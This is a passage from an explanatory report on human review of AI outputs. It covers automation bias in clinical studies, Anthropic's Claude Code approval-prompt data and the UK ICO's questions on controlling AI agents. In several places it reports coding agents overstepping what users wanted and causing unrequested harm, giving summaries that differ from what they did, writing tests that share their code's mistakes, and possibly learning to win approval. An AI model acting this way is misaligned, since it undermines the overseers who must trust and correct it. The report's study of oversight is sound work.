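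However, the edited drafts in the hospital trial mostly scored higher for quality than the documents clinicians wrote alone. This counts against the claim that software is redundant whenever the reviewer could have done the work. But in their review, Wang and colleagues report that factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36% even as documentation improved, which suggests that many of the checks were not thorough enough to find false statements, let alone omissions.

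It is therefore too strong to call review of general-purpose AI "incoherent", but Relins and Birks identify a real mistake in how organisations justify it. A police force may announce that software cuts the time to write a report from an hour to five minutes, and also promise that an officer carefully checks every report. If the careful check takes 40 minutes, the force saves only 15 minutes a report, and less if some have to be rewritten. If officers do finish in five minutes, the force gets the saving it announced without the careful check it promised.

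## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Reviewers miss some errors because they lack time, but they also accept wrong outputs when they have enough time, suitable training and the right evidence. This has several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a lighter workload helps a rushed reviewer but not one who expects trouble for overruling the software.

### Errors of commission and omission

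The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues put pilots, and later students, through simulated flights with an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid did not report an event that the instruments showed, or recommended an action that they contradicted. In the student study, published in 1999, people without the aid did better at monitoring than people with it, although both groups could read the same accurate instruments.

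The researchers distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes their explanation that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

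The officer who refused the cleaner's claim made an error of commission. An officer who overlooks a claimant's undeclared second job because it doesn't appear on the screen makes an error of omission. An agency can easily forget errors of omission because they involve no wrong recommendation.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. They presumably took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

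### Starting from the machine's answer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A reviewer who sees "Refuse" before opening the file may similarly look for reasons to refuse.

The best-known medical experiment on following wrong suggestions is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing and categorising breast images. Beside each image, they showed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that they had chosen themselves. They made the first ten ratings correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

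The table shows the results for each group. The group sizes come from the publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column combines the two accuracy figures for a set of 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
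| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Someone who copied every suggestion | – | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Only the very experienced group did better than someone who copied every suggestion would have, and the margin was small. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, misjudged over half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

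The experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Some of the wrongly labelled images may have been hard to rate anyway, and the correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figures. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is therefore the difference between good and bad advice, and the harm from bad advice compared with no advice may be much smaller. The very experienced group also had only five members, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

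A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a numerical anchor. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 80%" and a short interpretation. In about half of the cases each trainee saw, the estimate was far too high or too low. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of those with a misleading one. More advanced trainees, all of whom had completed a breast imaging placement, were almost unaffected, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

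The junior trainees rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, against 4 for the sound ones, so they had some doubts but often chose the wrong step anyway. The advanced trainees rated the misleading estimates at 1. This experiment also had no condition without AI, and its cases were text written by a language model, so it didn't test anyone's ability to read an image.

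People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. An agency that replaced its software with a senior colleague's written recommendation might therefore have a similar problem.

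### Wrong advice from a language model

Doctors can also follow wrong advice that they have chosen to consult. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

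Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three altered cases, physicians offered flawed advice scored about 23 points lower than the other group on those cases, and the drop was presumably larger among those who read the advice.

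The trial can't show that training fails, although people sometimes use it to argue against training. All the physicians had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also included no physicians working without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

A larger American trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, can answer that question. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model, which repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

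The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A standard AI model improved their accuracy, but a biased one lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. Showing the clinicians an explanation of each prediction did not significantly reduce that drop.

This study is stronger evidence that a bad output can leave a reviewer worse off than no output. Its figure is also smaller than the mammography experiment's, partly because it compares biased AI with no AI instead of with correct AI. Its main limit is that clinicians worked from written cases and X-rays in a survey, so they couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

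A reader's experience may matter more than these averages suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without the mark. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest they aren't.

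### Learning only from the cases the software picks

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, PLOS Digital Health, July 2026) tested in two online experiments whether physicians stop trusting a bad AI system after seeing enough of its mistakes. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

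The labels did not predict how much a patient would benefit from the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. At the 89% rate, the 30 patients with the worse label would have received about ten more doses, and about five more of them would have recovered.

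Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The average rating for the second group was about right, but the physicians had still withheld the drug from nearly half of those patients.

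In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was 0, but the physicians gave it 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest.

Part of the explanation may be that the labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. To discover that a drug is useless, physicians have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and saw many treated ones recover. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher, though Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove causation.

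The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. An officer who refuses every flagged claim without asking for payslips never sees the ones that would show the flag was wrong. Years of this work would make the officer more confident in the software without providing any evidence that it was accurate.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have treated the AI's labels as a tested medical protocol, which doctors usually have good reason to follow. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them that the AI was experimental. This could explain why they gave the drug unevenly. It explains less well why they rated a useless drug as fairly effective after watching 60 outcomes. But the experiments had no group without labels, and lay people in an earlier experiment made similar mistakes with labels that nobody had attributed to AI. The results are therefore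 better evidence that labels influence judgment than that people place special trust in machines.

### When errors are rare

Many reviewers rarely see a wrong output. If the agency's four officers split 10,000 claims a month equally over 20 working days, each handles 125 claims a day. At a 4% error rate, an officer sees about five wrong recommendations a day. At 1%, an officer sees roughly one a day, and at 0.1%, one every eight working days.

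People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

When errors become rare, a reviewer's attention may fade, as Bainbridge expected of people who monitor a control room. But even a fully attentive reviewer has good reason to demand stronger evidence before calling something an error. Suppose half of the agency's wrong recommendations involve a month of unusual income, and 2% of its correct ones do. If 4% of all recommendations are wrong, one that involves such a month has a 51% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that chance falls to 20%.

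An officer who overrides fewer recommendations after such an improvement may therefore be reasoning correctly. Refusing the claim without asking for payslips would still be a mistake, because a 20% chance of a wrongful refusal easily justifies the request. The rarity of errors does the most harm when the reviewer must decide immediately and has no easy way to find out more.

People also seem to monitor a system less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while software monitored the engines for problems. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and rose and fell for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose software had constant reliability had become much worse than the others at noticing when it missed a problem.

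### Workload

The same researchers repeated the test with volunteers who had only the engine gauges to watch. These volunteers noticed the failures very well, however steady the software was. The lapses in the first test thus depended on having other work to do. An officer with a queue of claims and a ringing phone is more like the volunteers in the first test, who were also flying the aircraft.

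Evidence from offices and clinics is thinner. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites recent reviews that found automation bias to be more common under time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. The two findings are consistent, since busy reviewers have less time for outputs that take longer to check.

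However, a reader's speed is not a reliable sign of overload. In the mammography experiment, average reading times fell during the session. The radiologists may have been tiring or trusting the suggestions more, but they may just as well have been getting used to the screen.

Giving reviewers more time also doesn't always stop them from accepting wrong outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient, far more than a benefits officer gets, and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

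### When an override costs more than an approval

Reviewers may also notice a wrong output and let it pass. The officer described earlier, who must write a 20-minute report for each override but none for an approval, has a reason to do so. Suppose that one in ten wrongly approved recommendations comes back to the officer who approved it and takes two hours to explain. An officer who is *certain* that a recommendation is wrong would then spend an average of 12 minutes on the consequences of approving it, compared with 20 minutes on overriding it. For an officer who is only half sure, the average for approving falls to 6 minutes.

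In this example, the agency has given an officer who isn't biased, inattentive or ignorant a personal incentive to make the wrong decision, and the claimant suffers the consequences. Officers who care about claimants are less likely to give in to that incentive, and presumably many do care, but an agency shouldn't rely on its staff to act against their own interests hundreds of times a month.

Experiments support the idea that incentives matter. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that participants in a version of their flight simulation showed less automation bias if they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to ignoring some of the available information and believing that the aid's judgement was better. If they are right, holding officers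 accountable for accuracy could reduce both kinds of error, but holding them accountable for speed wouldn't.

Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Although these risks balance in theory, a doctor may feel safer following the software if the patient's record includes only disagreements, because an investigator would notice a rejected warning much more easily than an accepted mistake.

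### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of 50 physicians mentioned earlier. Their median score was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians would have done much better by copying the model's answers. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

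Psychologists call the general reluctance to use a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave it that name in 2015, after experiments in which people could base a forecast on a statistical model or on human judgement. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

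People can also reasonably ignore a machine that performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who learns to ignore these alerts will usually be right, but will also dismiss the roughly one in eight that are for patients who need treatment.

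Whether reviewers rely too much or too little on a system seems to depend partly on their early experience with it. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and their readers came to trust the system, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model err before they had to choose whether to use it. The order of work probably matters too. A doctor who has already formed a diagnosis has a judgment to defend against the software, while an officer who sees "Refuse" first does not. Confidence has a similar effect. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

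The form of the advice may explain part of the difference between the two language-model trials. Physicians in Pakistan received finished recommendations, which are easy to adopt, while those in Goh and colleagues' trial had to write their own questions to the model and interpret its answers.

An agency can catch more wrong outputs without overriding more right ones, but only if its officers get better at telling the two apart. If they just become more suspicious, they override more of everything, so the catch rate and the wrongful override rate both go up. In the mammography results, inexperienced readers gave the wrong rating to 20% of the correctly labelled images and the right rating to 20% of the wrongly labelled ones, so their disagreement with a label carried hardly any information about whether it was right. Very experienced readers gave the wrong rating to 18% of the correctly labelled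 images but the right rating to 45.5% of the wrongly labelled ones. Telling the inexperienced readers to "trust the AI less" might have raised both of their figures and left them no better off.

Cues about the reliability of each output may help reviewers avoid accepting wrong ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw such cues.

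### Losing the skill to notice

The causes so far can affect a reviewer within a single session. Loss of skill takes longer, and may leave a reviewer unable to recognise a wrong output even with enough time and a strong incentive to check.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One of the main aims is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

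In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had grown used to such AI performed without it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). A fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean that doctors missed adenomas in 60 more patients per thousand.

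Later reviews differ on how to interpret this study. Van Zyl calls it the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can lower unaided performance. Sánchez treats it as an early signal, because the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors or patients. Patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the season may have affected the results. After the AI was introduced, doctors may also have examined different kinds of patients without it. The researchers still found a fall in unaided performance after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for ones they hadn't measured.

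Sánchez's reading is the safer one. Sánchez's search, updated in August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, so nobody appears to have replicated the result by then.

Even if AI did cause the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits rather than reduced their skill. They may have become used to waiting for a box on the screen, and so searched less actively when no box could appear. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. The regular unaided practice that Bainbridge recommended could correct such a habit fairly quickly, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

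New staff may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge's argument implies. Liu and colleagues call this "never-skilling". Studies like the Polish one couldn't detect it, because they compare experienced people with their own earlier performance. Researchers would need to follow two groups of trainees, one with AI and one without, long enough to see how well each group works unaided.

### From planted errors to ordinary work

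Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a usable system would make. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong in the mammography test and half of the outputs wrong in the Pakistani trial. They had little choice, because if only one suggestion in a thousand were wrong, a radiologist would have to read thousands of images before anyone could calculate what share of errors the radiologist catches. Cancer is also often much more common in these tests than in real screening, which finds about five or six cancers in every thousand women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases.

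It's unclear which way this distorts the results. Participants who see many mistakes may become suspicious, so their catch rate could be higher than in ordinary work, where errors are rare. But they also know that no patient will suffer, and they can't make the inquiries that a real case would allow, both of which would make their catch rate too low.

A few figures from practice suggest that reviewers catch more errors than the worst laboratory results imply. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that computers had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so they caught about three-quarters of the errors. But one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result, which is serious harm despite a fairly good catch rate.

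AI can also improve overall results even when the rate of automation bias is high. Suppose that, of the cancers an AI system misses, readers find 71% when they work alone but only 39% when they use the system, as in the eye-tracking study. If the system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, readers who use it miss about three more of those 10 than they would alone. They still find more cancers overall if the system helps them find at least four more of the other 90. If it misses 40 of every 100, they miss about 13 more of those 40 and would need to find 13 more of the other 60 to make up for it.

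The largest trial of AI in breast screening found no sign that readers overlooked many cancers because the AI hadn't marked them. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or the usual reading by two radiologists. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without it. If readers had overlooked many cancers, more women in the AI group should have developed symptoms before their next screening, but such cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per thousand women, against 1.76 without it). The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

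This result is compatible with the mammography experiment, because Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens to readers when a suggestion is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured the total effect of a system that was usually right. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations centred on trust and reliance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. The benefits agency would need both kinds of measurement. It can't use 20% or 45.5% as its own catch rate, because its errors are rarer, its officers have other work, and late wages are easier to confirm than a shadow on a mammogram if somebody asks for the payslips.

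## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI *agent* is software that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other programs to carry them out. A benefits officer gets one recommendation per claim, but someone supervising an agent may get dozens of permission requests in an afternoon, many of which make sense only if they know the agent's earlier steps.

Suppose the benefits agency decides to replace the single month's income with a three-month average, and a programmer gives the job to a coding agent. The agent asks for permission sixty times, to open a file, edit it, install a testing tool, run the tests, and so on. Early on it finds tax records with an empty month, and it writes the new rule to leave such months out of the average. The cleaner's record shows €1,000 for January, nothing for February and €2,000 for March. Her true average is €1,000, under the €1,200 limit. Without February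 it is €1,500, so the agency refuses her again under the new rule.

To catch this, the programmer would have to notice one line in one edit and know that late wages leave an empty month. The later requests don't reveal the problem. "Run the tests?" looks harmless, and the tests will pass if the agent wrote them on the same assumption. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to monitor the agent while pursuing their own goal, and that the agent produces plans, reasoning and technical commands faster than anyone can read them.

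### What Anthropic measured

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

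Users' settings are better evidence than the 97% figure, which proves little by itself because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

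| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have added only six catches to the check's 937.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain that drop, but not why testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. They may have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at their jobs, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a test environment with no real work in it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

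Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that every tester had a one-in-seven chance of stopping it, or that one tester in seven reads prompts carefully and would stop nearly all such commands. In the second case, an organisation could greatly improve review by choosing careful reviewers.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its report gives the testers' catch rate but not how often they refused safe commands. The earlier post gives figures close to both for the check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small, but the 83% catch rate on real cases is at least close to the 89% in the experiment.

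Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. It also relied on a model to grade the harm and included only users who had agreed to share their data.

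### From the data to fewer prompts

From 14 August, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Most users approve prompts without weighing each one.
2. Such users stop far fewer dangerous commands than the check does.
3. What held in the test also holds in ordinary work.
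4. Without the check, users would go on treating prompts as they do now.
5. The check brings no new harm large enough to cancel the gain.
6. So replacing the prompts with the check makes the agent safer to use.

The users' settings and the experiment support the claim about careless approval fairly well. The difference in catch rates is also large enough to be convincing despite considerable doubt about the test. If people protecting their own work caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still stop only about 41% of them.

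But those commands were clearly dangerous, and many serious mistakes aren't. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It would probably miss the cleaner's refusal, as would a tired programmer, because skipping an empty month is none of these.

New harm could come from people handing over more work. Anthropic reports that users of the check in its business plans complete about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). More changes mean more chances for something to go wrong, but a 25% increase is too small to cancel a drop in the harm rate as large as the one in the flagged sessions.

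The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that users would otherwise go on as they do now. That is realistic for a company choosing a default for its current customers, but it doesn't cover someone whose job is set up for reviewing, such as a colleague who sees only the five commands a day that touch live claims data, each with a plain statement of what it would change. None of these studies measured such a reviewer. Anthropic itself wrote in the earlier post that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

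The data therefore justify taking routine prompts away from people who click through them, but they don't show that people can't review an agent's actions. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it still advises users to review the actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

That advice depends on careful review by the same people who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in the test. It could still work if the check leaves them with few prompts. Suppose one of a programmer's 200 prompts is dangerous, and the check leaves four, including the dangerous one. The programmer can now spend several minutes on each prompt and has good reason to expect a dangerous one. People find things more easily when those things are more common, so this is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't reported a test of it.

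### When the design wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues start from the same fatigue and want developers to change what they ask of people. They argue that:

1. Oversight requires attention, critical judgement and skill in the underlying task.
2. Long use of automated systems weakens all three.
3. Today's agents do little to counteract this, and their constant requests and dense logs make it worse.
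4. So overseeing an agent gradually makes a person less able to oversee it.

They conclude that developers should treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities.

Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence for the claim about attention. The evidence on judgement and skill is weaker. It includes developers' accounts of their own work and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measured how well anyone oversees an agent. The distinction matters because a break can restore attention but not a skill that someone has lost or never learned.

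The paper also predicts a feedback loop. If a company trains or evaluates its agent by how often users approve, tired users will approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans more often, and the agent will produce more of them. The paper does not measure this effect in a working product. But when users approve 97% of prompts, an approval is very weak evidence that the action was right.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising a step in an agent's plan while it is still running takes much more effort than reading search results. They are replying to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Many Claude Code users adapted by switching off the approval prompts.

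Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that reading explanations takes attention, which people are running out of.

They agree with Anthropic that automated checks should handle anything that needs no judgement, and that human approval should be saved for decisions that do. They differ only in wanting to redesign the human role before giving up on it. They haven't shown that a redesigned role would let people stop 89% of dangerous commands, and it probably wouldn't. But a person who knows the benefit has a real advantage in deciding whether an empty month should count towards someone's income, if the question ever reaches them.

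### Four points for human judgement

A person can set limits before the agent starts, approve its plan, approve each action, or review the finished work. The example of the empty month shows what a person can judge at each stage.

| Point | What a person can judge | What stays hidden | The empty month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Which systems and data the agent must not touch | What the agent will do within the limits | Missed, but a ban on live claims data stops it reaching claimants |
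| The plan | Whether the goal and method are right | Details the plan omits; whether the agent will follow it | Caught if someone asks how the average treats empty months |
| Each action | Whether this one step is destructive | How the step fits with the others | Caught only by reading one edit closely |
| Finished work | Whether the result does what people wanted | Anything the reviewer doesn't think to test | Caught by trying the cleaner's pay record |

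*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how this works among 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

Limits have the advantage of not requiring anyone to be alert when the agent reaches one. Some developers listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent regardless of what they did. Limits also depend on the choices people make when setting them, as shown by the Claude Code users who allowed practically every command.

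Plans seem to get more scrutiny than single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is short, uses ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done any work, so it is easy to change. But the 39% doesn't measure how often developers catch errors, because a developer may reject a sound plan in favor of another method, and the developers in the interviews often went through several drafts. A plan can also be too vague to judge. For example, "Average the last three months of income" sounds right, so a reviewer could miss the only question that matters to the cleaner.

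The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track and that it was better to stop and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't need to watch because they gave their agents small tasks, which were quick to check at the end.

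### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found this difficult mainly because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another complained that each correction meant a new review, and developers worried that the agent might have altered other parts of the code.

The developers took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and several skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some let it work in areas they didn't know, and one released a feature in a programming language they had started learning within the past month. How closely they checked the work depended on the stakes. A developer whose code formed part of a larger system read and approved every line, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes.

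Reviewers can rely on passing tests instead of reading the code only if the tests don't share the code's mistakes. One developer suggested that people should take full responsibility for the tests and let AI rewrite the code as often as necessary. At the benefits agency, that would mean asking an experienced officer for awkward pay records, including one with no pay one month and double pay the next. The officer could spot the error without reading any code.

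Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is fair given the volume of code. But they interviewed people about their habits and didn't count the errors that got through, so the study can't show which shortcuts are safe. It also probably understates the current difficulty of review, since Anthropic now promotes leaving its agents to work for hours on large tasks.

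Removing the approval prompts also shifts work to the final review. Suppose a team reviews 40 pull requests a week at half an hour each, which takes 20 hours. If the agents' output rises by 25%, the team has 50 to review and needs 25 hours. If it still has only 20, the average review drops to 24 minutes, even though nobody decided to review less carefully.

### What the UK regulator is asking

The ICO ran a call for evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The call creates no binding rules, but *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the responses will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

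The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warned that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame an agent for errors. The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, has since said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, applies this to a firm whose agent looks up customers and updates their records. The firm is responsible for that use of the data, and the company that built the agent mostly isn't.

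In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence from the ICO. The ICO asks how organisations keep tamper-evident logs of which agent took which action, and how they show people afterwards what an agent did and whose data it used. It also asks how logs can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages, and what developers should tell the organisations that use their agents so that everyone's legal role is clear.

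These requests are mostly about reconstructing what happened, so they help someone who reviews finished work more than someone who approves each step. If an agent at the benefits agency fetched the cleaner's records, averaged them and drafted a refusal, a good log would show that the agent had skipped February. An officer who saw that entry before signing could correct the mistake.

A log can also make supervision look closer than it was, for example when it contains sixty entries marked "approved by user" but each approval took a second. The ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement require the reviewer to consider the data behind a decision, and giving permission to open a file hardly meets that requirement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries of its own work with the raw logs, because the summaries can differ from what the agent did.

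## Improving human review and testing whether it works

If an agency's officers miss errors, the agency can change when officers see the software's answer, how the screen presents it, how much work they have, or who checks their work afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments but few in ordinary work, so the agency has to find out whether a remedy works on the claims it handles.

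### Judging before seeing the answer

If officers stay too close to the recommendation because they see it first, they could record their own decision before the software shows its answer. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes the person think.

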